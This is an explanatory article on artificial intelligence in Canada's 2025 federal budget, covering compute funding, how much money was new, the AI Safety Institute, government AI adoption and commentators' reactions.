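# Artificial intelligence in Canada's 2025 federal budget

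## Federal AI funding from Budget 2024 to October 2025

Budget 2025, the first budget of Prime Minister Mark Carney's Liberal government, reached the House of Commons on 4 November 2025. The Government of Canada (2025) presented it as an "investment budget", with less money for running the government and more for workers, businesses and infrastructure. Its largest AI measure was $925.6 million for publicly supported computing. The government had already set aside most of that money, so it is hard to tell what was new without going back to the April 2024 budget.

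### How a budget counts money

A Canadian budget proposes spending but does not authorise it. According to the Government of Canada's *Supplementary Estimates (A), 2025-26*, Parliament must approve all government spending, either through existing law or through the appropriation bills it votes on each year. Before each appropriation bill, the President of the Treasury Board tables Estimates, which list the sums departments are requesting. Years can pass between a budget announcement and a payment to a company or laboratory.

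The amount listed for a measure can also be larger than what the budget adds to federal spending. Part of it may be previously provisioned, meaning that the government had already reserved the money in its fiscal plan and is only now identifying the measure it will fund. Part may come from a department's existing budget, which leaves the department less for other work. The remainder is net new money.

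The Government of Canada's *Budget 2024* (2024) deducts previously provisioned funds and existing departmental resources from the cost of some measures. It lists the cost of extending a tax credit to more critical-mineral producers as $705 million, then subtracts $610 million in previously provisioned funds, leaving $95 million. Existing departmental resources covered the full $3.1 million cost of a review of labour disputes at ports, so its net cost was zero. The AI lines in the same tables carry neither deduction, so by the government's own accounting the whole AI package was net new money.

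### The $2.4 billion package

The federal research councils have paid for AI research since at least 2008. In 2017 the government added a national plan, the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy, which it renewed in 2021. In *Federal budget to pump $2B into AI compute*, the journalist Murad Hemmadi (2024) put its cost by then at $568.8 million. Most of that helped universities recruit and keep leading researchers, who worked with three institutes: Mila in Montreal, the Vector Institute in Toronto and Amii in Edmonton.

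These researchers were short of compute, the processing power needed to train and run AI systems. Hemmadi cited a count by The Dais, a think tank, that found 41 petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second) of academic or public computing capacity in Canada in November 2023. Britain had 82 and the United States almost 3,726. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada, the non-profit that shares out public computing time, received requests in 2022 for almost five times the AI chip time it could offer.

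Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced the response on 7 April 2024, nine days before the budget itself. The Prime Minister of Canada (2024) listed six measures, and the budget document confirms each amount:

| Measure | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Compute: a fund to subsidise access, and a strategy to build capacity in Canada | $2 billion | Five years from 2024-25 |
| AI start-ups, and adoption in sectors such as farming and health care, through the Regional Development Agencies | $200 million | Five years from 2024-25 |
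| AI Assist, a National Research Council program for small and medium-sized firms | $100 million | Five years from 2024-25 |
| Retraining for workers whose jobs AI may disrupt | $50 million | Four years from 2025-26 |
| An AI safety institute | $50 million | Five years from 2024-25 |
| An office to begin enforcing the proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act | $5.1 million | 2025-26 |

These add up to $2,405.1 million, 83 per cent of it for compute. The budget document applies the $2.4 billion label to only the first four rows, which come to $2.35 billion. It lists the safety institute and the enforcement office separately, along with $3.5 million for the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, an international body. This is why totals for the package vary slightly.

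Budget 2024 planned a slow start to this spending. For the first four rows together, it scheduled $85 million in 2024-25, $210 million in 2025-26, $440 million in 2026-27, $720 million in 2027-28 and $895 million in 2028-29. Only $295 million, about an eighth of the total, was due before the end of March 2026. The Logic (2024), a business news site, pointed out at the time that $1.6 billion was left for the last two years.

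### The Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Strategy

The government spent the summer of 2024 consulting more than 1,000 researchers, companies and other interested parties, and in December it published its plan for the $2 billion. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Strategy* divides the money into three streams. (The department, ISED for short, runs most federal AI programs.)

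Up to $700 million goes to private data centres through a competition called the AI Compute Challenge. Companies, consortiums and partnerships between universities and industry can propose to build or expand AI data centres in Canada. *Canada to spend hundreds of millions to build new AI supercomputer* (Hemmadi, 2024) reports that the money passes through the Strategic Innovation Fund, which typically covers part of a project's cost and expects repayment. In return, operators must set aside significant capacity at reasonable prices for Canadian companies.

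Up to $1 billion pays for public computing. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Appearance before the Standing Committee on Science and Research* (2025), a set of briefing notes for the minister, breaks this down into $705 million for a large Canadian-owned supercomputer, $95 million for a smaller secure facility under Shared Services Canada and the National Research Council, and $200 million to expand existing systems in the meantime. The supercomputer and the secure facility together come to $800 million, the same amount that Budget 2025 later drew from previously provisioned funds.

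The remaining $300 million is the AI Compute Access Fund, which pays part of smaller Canadian firms' computing costs. It opened for applications in June 2025. A successful firm could receive between $100,000 and $5 million, covering two-thirds of its eligible costs from a Canadian cloud service or half from a foreign one, according to *Canadian government opens $300-million AI Compute Access Fund in latest AI commitment* (2025), from the technology news site BetaKit.

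The strategy uses the word "sovereign" to mean different things. The public supercomputer must be both in Canada and Canadian-owned. The AI Compute Challenge requires a site in Canada, while the Access Fund also covers foreign computing but pays less for it. The fund is more lenient because new data centres take years to build and start-ups had bills to pay in the meantime. Many start-ups had pressed the government to put as much of the $2 billion as possible into immediate subsidies, which received 15 per cent of it.

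### What had gone out by autumn 2025

On 6 November 2025, two days after the new budget, Senator Katherine Hay asked how much of the 2024 money the government had used. Pierre Moreau, the government's representative in the Senate, gave no figure. He spoke about a research tax credit and the new budget's $925 million, ran out of time and promised to send the information, according to the Senate of Canada's *Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Strategy* (2025).

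The largest individually announced award went to Cohere, a Toronto company that develops AI models. Hemmadi (2025) reported in *Budget reveals how Ottawa plans to make data-centre deals* that Cohere received $240 million in federal financing in December 2024 to pay for compute at a new data centre in Cambridge, Ontario, built by the American company CoreWeave. ISED's briefing notes also list $20 million over four years for each of the three AI institutes, and up to $30 million over three years for VITAL, a project led by a Toronto hospital network to prepare near real-time clinical data for AI research.

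These commitments total about $330 million, or a sixth of the $2 billion, assuming that Cohere's financing counts toward the strategy. The total excludes whatever the Digital Research Alliance and the National Research Council received for their own systems, because the briefing notes don't list those amounts separately. The government will have paid out much less than it committed, since several of the awards run for years.

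The government had not yet announced any payments from the Access Fund, which was meant to be the quick part of the strategy. Applications closed on 31 July 2025, and Evan Solomon, the minister for AI, later told the Standing Committee on Science and Research (2025) that the fund had received more than 1,300. If the fund had accepted them all, the average award would have been about $230,000, close to the bottom of its range, so most applicants would probably receive little or nothing. The first awards came only in May 2026, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2026). The department's notes from December 2025 still listed no recipient for the $705 million supercomputer.

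### The Canadian AI Safety Institute

The safety institute progressed fastest of the smaller items in Budget 2024. The government launched the Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI) in November 2024 with the promised $50 million over five years. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025) describes a small organisation in which an office inside the department handles policy and international relations, while other bodies carry out the research.

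The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a research funding organisation, manages one stream, in which researchers propose the projects. CIFAR announced ten "Catalyst" projects in June 2025, on subjects including misinformation and the alignment of AI models with human values. Two longer collaborations began in the month of the budget, one on AI-generated material in the justice system and the other on models' bias against dialects. In the other stream, the government chooses the subjects and the National Research Council runs the work. By late 2025 this stream had produced 13 projects, including studies of deepfake detection, the risks of autonomous AI agents, and ways of testing models.

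CAISI also did a good deal of international work for its size. It was a founding member of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and hosted one of the network's meetings in Vancouver. It co-led the network's research on AI-generated content with Australia, and contributed Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu to joint tests of how models behave in different languages.

On 30 July 2025 the Government of Canada (2025) announced that CAISI would give $1 million, through CIFAR, to the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project. This was a tenth of CAISI's average annual budget. The project funds alignment research, which aims to make advanced AI systems act reliably and without unintended harm. It had about $29 million from an international group of funders and offered researchers computing time and grants of up to $1.8 million.

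### The lost AI law and the new government

The $5.1 million for enforcement depended on the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which never passed. The government had introduced it in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27. The act would have regulated AI in the private sector, focusing mainly on systems that could seriously affect health, safety or human rights. A House of Commons committee was about to begin reviewing the bill clause by clause when Trudeau announced the money for a commissioner's office. The bill lapsed in January 2025, when Trudeau had Parliament prorogued, ending the session.

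Canada therefore had no general AI law at the start of the fiscal year in which enforcement was to begin, and it still had none in December 2025, according to ISED's briefing notes. Existing privacy, copyright and criminal law applied to some uses of AI. The government also relied on CAISI's research and a voluntary 2023 code of conduct with 46 signatories.

Carney succeeded Trudeau in March 2025, won an election in April and in May made Solomon the country's first minister for AI. In June, Hemmadi (2025) reported in *Ottawa will spend big to back Canadian AI, Solomon says* that the new minister wanted to move away from "over-indexing on warnings and regulation" and get government and business to use more AI. In August the government signed an agreement with Cohere to explore where the company's tools could improve public services. Solomon still planned to table AI and privacy bills, but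 warned that a minority government might struggle to pass them.

He also wanted a new national AI strategy, and in late September he started a 30-day "sprint" to gather advice for it. A task force of 28 experts consulted their own networks while the public answered questions online. Infrastructure was one of eight themes, according to Signal49's *AI on the Horizon* (2025). The public portal drew more than 11,000 submissions, the most in the department's history. But the sprint ended on 31 October, four days before the budget, and BetaKit (2025) wrote that the budget was unlikely to reflect the task force's advice.

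### What industry asked for

Companies had made their requests separately. In its budget-day survey, BetaKit reported that the Council of Canadian Innovators, which lobbies for growing technology firms, was asking the government to build sovereign AI and cloud infrastructure and to hire Canadian companies to do it. The Canadian SHIELD Institute, a think tank the council had set up, wanted critical AI intellectual property to stay in Canada.

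Data-centre developers wanted customers and cheaper credit. John Watson of the telecommunications company Bell told Hemmadi that governments should commit to buying compute from Canadian-owned providers and offer tax incentives to companies that did the same. Bell was planning six data centres in British Columbia. Simon Ahdoot, the head of the Montreal hardware firm Hypertec, thought the government should not pay for data centres directly but could underwrite borrowing by those who built or used them. Both men's firms stood to gain from the policies they proposed. Ahdoot's proposal would have looked cheaper in a budget, but it would have left taxpayers exposed to losses if demand for AI computing fell.

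In its fall economic statement of December 2024, the Trudeau government committed $15 billion in loans and equity for data centres that Canadian pension funds would also back. It hoped to generate $45 billion in projects, but the program never launched. Speaking in Toronto the day before the budget, Solomon said he was seeing "dozens and dozens of data-centre term sheets" and many requests for a government backstop. He said Ottawa would need some data centres for its own sensitive data but was "not here to necessarily support a huge industry".

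## What Budget 2025 proposed for AI

Almost all of the budget's AI money was for public computing. Data-centre developers got little of what they had asked for. Private projects got an offer of talks and possible investment from a federal bank. The government also planned to use much more AI in its own departments, partly to save money.

### Compute

The largest AI measure in the Government of Canada's *Budget 2025* (2025) is $925.6 million over five years, from 2025-26, for "large-scale sovereign public AI infrastructure". The funding is meant to increase the supply of compute in Canada and give public and private researchers access to it. The budget's AI section does not specify the new system's size, location or operator, or whether a "sovereign" system must have a Canadian owner.

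The section also mentions a "Sovereign Canadian Cloud" but does not define it or give it a separate budget. In *The Future is Now*, Signal49 Research treats the whole $925.6 million as the cost of this cloud and expects it to serve fields with very sensitive data, such as health care and public finances. The government's description of the money, however, focuses on research. A machine for university scientists and a cloud for hospital records would need different security and access rules, so it was unclear in November 2025 what the money would buy.

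The budget proposed two measures for private data centres but gave no amount for either. Solomon would look for promising projects and sign memoranda of understanding with them. The government also intended to let the Canada Infrastructure Bank invest in AI infrastructure. The bank is a federal corporation that finances public works alongside private investors. By December 2024 it had committed more than $13 billion to over 70 projects in areas such as clean power, transit and broadband.

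These two measures replaced the $15 billion in loans and equity that the Trudeau government had promised. For that plan, the Government of Canada (2024) required pension funds to put in their own capital at a ratio of two to one. Its Fall Economic Statement reported that seven funds were interested and promised more details in Budget 2025, but the budget's AI section contains none. Carney's government left both the amount and the terms to later negotiation, which gave it flexibility but gave developers no commitment they could use to seek a loan.

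The government also said it would have a new AI strategy by the end of 2025 and would consider whether to offer new AI incentives. It cited an OECD estimate that adopting AI could raise productivity growth by 1.1 percentage points a year for ten years, but the budget's AI section had no new money to help businesses adopt it.

### How much of the money was new

The budget's cost table puts the compute money on the same line as TechStat, a small program at Statistics Canada. It then subtracts the money that the government already had. In millions of dollars:

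| | 2025-26 | 2026-27 | 2027-28 | 2028-29 | 2029-30 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gross cost of the AI measures | 5 | 11 | 186 | 677 | 67 | 946 |
| Previously provisioned funds | -4 | -5 | -181 | -610 | 0 | -800 |
| Existing departmental resources | -1 | -6 | -5 | -4 | -4 | -21 |
| Net new money | 0 | 0 | 0 | 63 | 63 | 125 |

The last row is calculated from the three above it, and its yearly figures add up to 126 rather than 125 because of rounding. About $125 million of the $946 million, or 13 per cent, was net new, and none of that falls before April 2028. The chapter containing the AI measures has a net cost of $13.3 billion over the five years, and AI accounts for less than one per cent of it.

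These costs are listed by the year in which the government records them as expenses, which may not be the year in which it pays them. For example, if the government buys a computer for $500 million and expects to use it for five years, it pays the full amount at once but records an expense of $100 million in each of the five years, a practice called amortisation.

An annex to the budget lists the compute money under amortisation of federal capital, a category for buildings, equipment and other property that the government acquires. Amortisation normally spreads the cost of a machine fairly evenly, but the yearly cost here jumps from $181 million to $673 million in 2028-29 and drops to $63 million a year later. That looks more like one large payment falling due, and the notes to the table don't explain it. The figures are therefore a poor guide to when a builder would be paid.

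The classification also helped the government with its promise to cover day-to-day spending entirely from revenue by 2028-29 and borrow only for capital investment. The $673 million for compute falls in that year but does not affect the target because it counts as capital.

### Where the $800 million came from

The government did not say in which earlier document it had set aside the $800 million, and analysts disagree. Signal49 Research traces the money to Budget 2024, while the Dais' *Reflections on Canada's 2025 Federal Budget* traces it to the Fall Economic Statement of December 2024.

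The government announced the same $2 billion for AI compute three times in 2024. It promised the money in Budget 2024 in April. Its December strategy then allocated "the full $2 billion from Budget 2024" (Government of Canada, *Canada to drive billions in investments to build domestic AI compute capacity*, 2024). Later that month, it announced the $2 billion strategy again in the Fall Economic Statement (Government of Canada, *Investing in Jobs and Growth*, 2024).

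The statement added some detail. *Highlights from the 2024 Fall Economic Statement* (2024), a summary by the technology industry association TECHNATION, lists up to $1.2 billion for the AI Compute Access Fund, private projects and existing public systems. It lists no use for the remaining $800 million, which is the same amount that Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada later gave as the combined budget of the planned supercomputer and the secure government facility.

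The dates also match, because the previously provisioned money in Budget 2025's table runs out in 2028-29, the last year of Budget 2024's five-year plan. Most likely, Budget 2024 created the reserve, the Fall Economic Statement itemised $1.2 billion of the $2 billion, and Budget 2025 assigned the rest. This is an inference from matching amounts and dates, but it explains why both analysts could find support for their answers.

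If the $925.6 million in Budget 2025 includes the $800 million already planned for the two public facilities, the budget raised their funding by 16 per cent. Total funding for the compute strategy would have gone from $2 billion to about $2.13 billion. In the Senate of Canada's *Question Period* (2025), Senator Katherine Hay described the $2 billion of 2024 as "followed by another $1 billion" in the new budget, which would then count most of that $1 billion twice.

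### Measuring AI's effects

The Artificial Intelligence and Technology Measurement Program (TechStat) would cost $25 million over six years, starting in 2025-26, and $4.5 million a year after that. Statistics Canada would use it to measure how organisations use AI and how AI affects society, the labour force and the economy. The five-year table above includes about $21 million of this, and the rest falls in the sixth year.

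Statistics Canada has to fund TechStat entirely from its existing budget, which Budget 2025 cuts by $54 million in 2026-27 and by $108.1 million in 2028-29. To save that much, the agency planned to collect some data less often, rely more on statistical modelling, and publish less detail in data sets it considers less relevant. TechStat's funding is roughly four per cent of the eventual cuts. Still, the agency would be starting new measurements while reducing others, and studies of AI's effect on jobs may need some of the older labour data for comparison.

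### AI in the public service

Budget 2025 sets out its plans for AI inside government in a separate chapter on efficiency. A new Office of Digital Transformation would identify useful technology, put it into use and extend it across departments. It would also look for procurement rules to eliminate, and would bring in private-sector expertise to speed up AI adoption.

Shared Services Canada, which runs much of the government's common IT, would develop a "made-in-Canada AI tool" that any department could use. It would partner with the Department of National Defence and the Communications Security Establishment, Canada's signals-intelligence agency. *Budget shows what Carney's big promises will cost* (Reevely, 2025) described these two partners as supervising the work. Canadian AI companies would help build the tool, which was meant to keep government data in the country and give those companies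 business.

The Government of Canada's shorter summary of its plans, *Canada Strong Budget 2025* (2025), refers instead to the "near-term procurement" of sovereign AI tools, which sounds more like buying existing products than developing one. The chapter's cost table has no line for the tool or the new office. Shared Services Canada would have to develop the tool while finding savings of $159.3 million in 2026-27, rising to $318.5 million in 2028-29.

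Those savings are part of the Comprehensive Expenditure Review, in which most departments had to find cuts of up to 15 per cent over three years. The government expected the review's yearly savings to grow from $9 billion in 2026-27 to $13 billion in 2028-29. Many departments included AI in their plans. The table lists some of the clearer examples, with the savings each department expected from what the budget calls modernising its operations.

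| Department | Planned use of AI | Savings from modernising operations, 2028-29 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared Services Canada | Automating common IT support requests | $318.5 million |
| Fisheries and Oceans | Replacing paper-based fisheries management, along with other digital tools | $193.8 million |
| Public Services and Procurement | Chatbots and self-service tools | $190.8 million |
| Employment and Social Development | Automating internal processes | $101.7 million |
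| Transport | Automating repetitive back-office work | $86.2 million |
| Justice | Analytics and automation for routine legal work | $43.5 million |
| Finance | Automation and AI for research | $21.3 million |

The last column includes savings from measures other than AI. Employment and Social Development's figure, for example, also covers plans to give up office space, merge management functions, hire fewer consultants and travel less. The government-wide total is an even poorer measure of savings from AI. Modernising operations accounts for $25.2 billion of the review's savings over four years, but about $10.3 billion of that comes from the Royal Canadian Mounted Police and Veterans Affairs, nearly all of it from indexing pensions differently and paying less per gram for medical cannabis.

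The Canada Revenue Agency made the most specific forecast, estimating that automating parts of its risk scoring would halve the repetitive tasks involved. Staff could then spend more time on complicated cases and the backlog of unpaid tax. The agency also planned to use AI and automation to check tax returns and collect debts. The government expected the agency's changes to improve its finances by about $4 billion over five years, on top of the review's ordinary cuts. Much of this depends on staff collecting more tax, so it's hard to say how much of the improvement would come from the software. From April 2026, the agency would also use AI to avoid unnecessary audits of low-risk claims for the research tax credit.

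The review would cut an estimated 16,000 full-time positions, about 4.5 per cent of the federal workforce as of March 2025. Around 650 of them were executive posts. With departures already under way, the government expected to employ roughly 330,000 people by 2028-29, about 40,000 fewer than at the peak in 2023-24. It wanted to make as much of the reduction as possible through attrition and early retirement.

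The government did not estimate how many of the 16,000 positions would be cut because of AI. Departments were also closing programs, merging offices and removing layers of management, and some of those changes would have eliminated jobs without any new technology. AI may play a larger role in later rounds of savings. The government aimed to save another $7.75 billion over three years from 2027-28, and named the spread of AI through the public service as one theme for future spending reviews.

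### Research and safety

The budget proposed up to $1.7 billion to recruit more than a thousand researchers from abroad. Of this, $1 billion over 13 years would fund research chairs at Canadian universities, and $400 million over seven years would equip them through the Canada Foundation for Innovation. Another $133.6 million would help doctoral students and postdoctoral fellows move to Canada, and up to $120 million would help universities hire assistant professors. The budget's five-year table includes only $879 million of the total because some of the funding extends beyond five years.

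AI researchers could benefit from all of these, but the government reserved none of the money for them. In its December 2025 briefing notes, ISED nevertheless describes the recruitment program as support for AI research. That is fair in that AI researchers are eligible, but how much of the money goes to AI will depend on whom the universities hire.

The budget reduced existing research funding. The three federal granting councils, which fund most academic research, received a savings target of 2 per cent, or $83 million a year in total, instead of the usual 15 per cent. The Canada Foundation for Innovation would lose about $80 million over five years as some of its programs expired, according to the Canadian Association of University Teachers' *Budget 2025 analysis*. The foundation's new $400 million is for the recruits' equipment, so laboratories without a recruit could still end up with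 less.

The bodies that deliver AI programs faced deeper cuts. ISED had to save $723.8 million in 2026-27 and $936.5 million in 2028-29, mostly by ending or reducing programs. It would not renew some of the funding for the Global Innovation Clusters, industry groups that help companies adopt new technology. One of them, Scale AI, specialises in AI. In 2024, the Trudeau government had promised the clusters $150 million over three years to continue their AI work. The budget doesn't specify which cluster funding would end, so the loss to AI is unknown.

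The National Research Council had to save $95.3 million in 2026-27 and twice that by 2028-29. It planned to give up some areas of research and to adjust its contributions to small firms under the Industrial Research Assistance Program. The council also runs AI Assist, shares responsibility for the secure computing facility and carries out the government-directed half of CAISI's research. The regional agencies distributing Budget 2024's $200 million for AI start-ups and adoption also faced cuts, reaching $203.5 million in 2028-29. The government did not specify what would happen to AI projects at any of these bodies.

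CAISI received no money in the budget's AI section. It is also absent from the cost tables of the two chapters that contain the AI measures, from the list of capital investments and from the annex on departmental cuts. TechStat would study how AI affects the economy and society, but it wouldn't do CAISI's job of testing whether advanced models are dangerous.

CAISI could continue without new money because its original $50 million covered five years from 2024-25. A month after the budget, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada still listed that sum among its current programs. CAISI had begun work on all three of its research priorities for the year: assessing the risks of AI systems, studying their real-world behaviour, and developing ways to make them safer. It had also signed an agreement with Cohere to cooperate on safety research and testing, according to the department's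 note on the institute.

CAISI was still exposed to the cuts at ISED and the National Research Council, since it relies on both. Digital Watch Observatory's *Canada expands AI strategy with safety measures* reports that CAISI's next new funding, another $50 million, came in the national AI strategy of June 2026.

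## How commentators compared it with Budget 2024

Budget 2025 offered about 40 per cent as much AI money as Budget 2024, and about a twentieth as much new money. The table compares the AI package of April 2024 with the AI measures of November 2025.

| | Budget 2024 | Budget 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Total AI money | $2,405.1 million | $950.6 million |
| Net new money | $2,405.1 million | About $125 million |
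| Compute | $2 billion | $925.6 million |
| Adoption by firms | $300 million | None |
| Retraining | $50 million | None specific to AI |
| Safety and regulation | $55.1 million | None |
| Public service | None in the package | A shared AI tool and a new office, with no amount given |
| Measurement | None in the package | $25 million, from Statistics Canada's existing budget |

Programs marked "None" in the 2025 column could still have money from Budget 2024. Most of that money covered the five years to March 2029, so CAISI and the programs for firms still had funding when Carney's government tabled its budget. The table leaves out broader programs in which AI has no fixed share, such as the $1.7 billion for recruiting researchers.

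### How much was new

Two days after the budget, The Dais wrote that "almost 90%" of the budget's direct AI funding was not new. That is slightly high, since the $800 million in previously provisioned funds is 86 per cent of the $925.6 million for compute. Adding TechStat's $25 million to both amounts raises the share to 87 per cent. Adding it only to the previously provisioned funds gives 89 per cent, which may be how the think tank got its figure.

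Other commentators also noticed how little of the money was new. The Canadian Union of Public Employees (CUPE), in *Federal government fails workers on AI*, counted $125.6 million in new funding. *Economic sovereignty and supporting Canadian businesses must be top priorities* (Lowey, 2025) reports a briefing in which Laurent Carbonneau, policy director of the Council of Canadian Innovators, gave almost the same figure. Carbonneau described the rest as what remained of the 2024 package. That money was only part of the remainder, since the AI Compute Access Fund and the AI Compute Challenge had their own allocations.

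In June, Senator Katherine Hay asked how much of the $2.4 billion from Budget 2024 had reached companies and research institutes (Senate of Canada, 2025). She asked again in November, and also asked how the unspent balance would work with the new funding. Pierre Moreau ran out of time before he reached either question. Senator Claude Carignan remarked, "There was nothing written on the card" (Senate of Canada, *Debates of the Senate*, 2025). Most of the new funding was probably the unspent balance from 2024.

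The Dais approved of the lack of new programs, which it took as a sign that the government was waiting for the results of its 30-day consultation. Announcing programs before anyone had read the submissions would have made the consultation look pointless. But the government committed to its most expensive AI project, the public computing system, without waiting for the results.

The new strategy also came later than the Dais could have expected, since Solomon had promised it by the end of 2025. On 3 December he told a House of Commons committee that it would come in 2026 and did not explain the delay, according to Global News' *Ottawa’s ‘refreshed’ AI strategy delayed to next year, minister says* (2025). The government published it seven months after the budget.

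### Safety and adoption

In *Federal budget 2025*, published in The Conversation, Nicolas Chartier-Edwards and co-authors argued that the budget played down regulation and safeguards because its funding was "geared chiefly toward adoption". They thought the budget overlooked the risks of relying too heavily on AI. They pointed to eight federal agencies that planned to cut operating costs with AI-heavy technologies, and to its funding for dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses.

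Commentators who said safeguards got little attention were right. The budget's AI section had no money for CAISI and no replacement for the lapsed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. When Senator Colin Deacon asked when the government would update the 40-year-old Privacy Act, which covers personal information held by federal departments, Moreau pointed to planned amendments to the separate privacy law for businesses. The budget includes two such amendments, neither about AI, in its chapters on the economy and security. One would create a right to data mobility to make data easier to share across the economy, and the other would clarify how information can be shared to fight money laundering.

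The claim about funding is weaker. Compute accounts for 97 per cent of the money in Budget 2025's AI section, and firms got nothing new to help them adopt AI. The budget promoted adoption through its plans for the public service, which had no separate funding. By spending alone, Budget 2024 favoured adoption more, with $300 million for firms and $55.1 million, only 2.3 per cent of the package, for safety and regulation.

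The larger change was in ministers' stated goals. Solomon had already complained of too much emphasis on warnings and regulation. In 2026 he told senators that Canada's leadership in AI was "not a birthright" and that the country had to fight for it by investing in compute, helping companies grow at home and keeping talent and intellectual property in Canada. That February, the government made a similar case to the House science committee, arguing that small and medium-sized companies needed computing power to "build, use and scale new technologies here at home" (House of Commons, 2026).

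In the same appearance, which the Senate of Canada published, Solomon acknowledged public concern, saying, "If people feel left behind, adoption will stall." Techcouver (2025) cited a survey by the staffing company Express Employment in which 63 per cent of Canadian workers worried that AI would significantly reduce job opportunities, and 46 per cent feared that it could eliminate their own jobs. The article described the budget as "a strong step forward" but called for clearer governance and more help for workers.

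The Dais, a think tank, welcomed Budget 2025's substantial retraining money for workers hurt by American tariffs. But the budget had nothing to replace the $50 million that Budget 2024 had set aside for workers whose jobs AI might disrupt. The Dais also wanted the government to teach people of all ages how to use AI safely, starting in schools.

### Military uses

None of the six AI measures announced in 2024 was military, but Budget 2025's defence chapter gives ISED $656.9 million over five years to develop and commercialise dual-use technologies. The government named AI as one of seven eligible industries, along with aerospace, automotive, marine, cybersecurity, biodefence and life sciences, but did not divide the money among them. An equal split would give AI about $94 million, not far below the net new money for compute.

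Two other measures could pay for military AI. The government planned to spend $68.2 million over three years on BOREALIS, a defence research bureau. Lowey says it is meant to build sovereign AI and quantum tools, though BetaKit's *#Budget2025 hints at full scope of federal government’s defence agenda* points out that the budget gives no details of its mandate. Another $10.9 billion over five years would upgrade the digital infrastructure of the armed forces, the Department of National Defence and the Communications Security Establishment. The budget doesn't specify how much of that is for AI.

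Chartier-Edwards and co-authors therefore had good reason to discuss defence, and the emphasis on dual-use technology was deliberate. Less than two weeks before the budget, the defence minister, David McGuinty, had promised to place "a premium" on it, according to Medicine Hat News' *McGuinty says Canada’s first defence industrial strategy will land weeks after budget* (2025). But the dual-use program is less than one per cent of the $81.8 billion for the armed forces, and a quarter of that money is for recruitment, pay and health care. The AI tool that National Defence would help develop was not a weapon but a tool for office use across the government.

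People in the defence industry welcomed the budget. Matthew Lombardi, of the defence newsletter The Icebreaker, told BetaKit that BOREALIS resembled DARPA, the American military's research agency, and that he was "very bullish" about the budget's defence commitments. He was still waiting for details of how the government would carry them out.

### Which companies would benefit

The Council of Canadian Innovators made the most favourable comparison with the previous budget. Carbonneau called Budget 2024 "the worst in memory for innovators" and Budget 2025 a promising step. He objected to the 2024 increase in the share of capital gains subject to tax, which Carney's government had since cancelled. His objection did not concern the 2024 AI package, which was much larger than the 2025 package he praised.

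The council also welcomed a more generous research tax credit, which would help AI start-ups and other technology companies. Signal49 Research expected tax write-offs for business investment to do more for innovation than anything else in the budget. It judged the innovation agenda as a whole "incremental at most" and thought the budget gave smaller firms too little help to adopt new technology.

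The council's main worry was that foreign companies would end up with the money. Its president, Benjamin Bergen, told BNN Bloomberg (2025) that this was "predominantly an inputs budget", in which the government had committed billions without yet showing what they would produce. Daniel Perry, the council's director of federal affairs, wanted a legal definition of a Canadian company. He warned that without one, most of the sovereign compute funding could go to hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, which are nearly all American. He said in Digital Journal's *CCI* that contracts, not announcements, create scale.

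Cohere had already spent its 2024 federal financing on compute from the American company CoreWeave. An opposition MP later described the deal to the minister as a handout to CoreWeave, according to openparliament.ca. But Cohere received computing power in return, and Hemmadi reported that other Canadian AI companies would use the same centre. The deal shows that a program can meet the government's test of keeping compute in Canada while much of the revenue goes abroad.

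Ownership also affects who can demand access to data. In the Senate, Hay asked Solomon how Canada would protect data from laws such as the American CLOUD Act, which lets US authorities demand data from American providers even if they store it abroad. According to the Progressive Senate Group's *Senator Hay questions the Minister of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Innovation*, she doubted that complete independence was practical and expected Canada would have to work with American companies.

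Signal49 called the proposed sovereign cloud "a welcome addition" but wanted the government to invest more in Canadian cloud providers and buy more from them. A senior official told Hemmadi that the government's deals with data-centre developers could include a revenue guarantee or an agreement to buy some of their capacity, but neither option had been funded yet. Bell had asked for such a purchase agreement before the budget. Hypertec's main request was for lower borrowing costs, which a revenue guarantee could provide.

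Solomon said the government had to be "as careful as every other investor" because demand for AI computing might not rise smoothly. Switching suppliers would also be slow. ISED had estimated that moving its own computing away from Amazon Web Services would take up to three years, and that the only likely alternatives were other hyperscalers. To buy Canadian, the government would therefore have to help create suppliers before it could rely on them.

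Commentators agreed less about what the public computing system should be for. Carbonneau wanted an AI strategy with less academic research and more practical applications, supported by good Canadian data sets. He thought the government needed sovereign compute for its most sensitive work, such as defence and intelligence. CUPE wanted the new system to serve the public sector, with health, education, tax and immigration data on publicly owned servers. It objected to Canadian corporate owners as well as American ones. The budget's plan to give public and private researchers access to the system did not fully satisfy either of them.

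Some commentators were more positive about the focus on infrastructure. In Gowling WLG's *Canada's 2025 budget invests in AI infrastructure*, Naïm Antaki, a lawyer who co-leads the firm's AI group, said it was "definitely the right time" to think about infrastructure, because companies can't develop or sell AI without computing power. In *Canada's proposed federal budget prioritizes AI investment, initiatives*, an analysis for the International Association of Privacy Professionals, Urquhart thought the plans could be "transformative if implemented well", and "bluster" otherwise.

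Policy Options (2026) questioned the government's priorities more broadly. It found Carney's case for sovereignty compelling, but thought that his $115 billion for infrastructure such as ports, pipelines and railways addressed only one part of global competition. The compute measure is less than one per cent of that amount. In November 2025, the Dais had urged the government to treat strategic digital infrastructure as a nation-building project and advance it through the new Major Projects Office.

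### Public servants and statistics

Both supporters and opponents of the plans for AI in government criticized them. The Dais noted that the budget had no money to train public servants in AI and would cut training at the Canada School of Public Service. It also found no dedicated funding for the Office of Digital Transformation and little sign that departments would hire developers or designers. The main exception was an exchange program that would bring in 50 leaders from technology, finance, science and other fields. The Logic added that the budget didn't explain how the new office would work with the Canadian Digital Service, which already had about 250 people improving online services.

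CUPE objected to the plan itself. It expected the government to replace workers with AI without proper consultation, leaving the public to deal with chatbots and automated decisions. It considered this a form of privatisation when a company supplied the software. The union also argued that the memorandums of understanding in the budget would give technology companies influence over the public service. Those agreements were for data-centre projects, so they are weak evidence. The agreement Cohere signed with the government in August is a better example.

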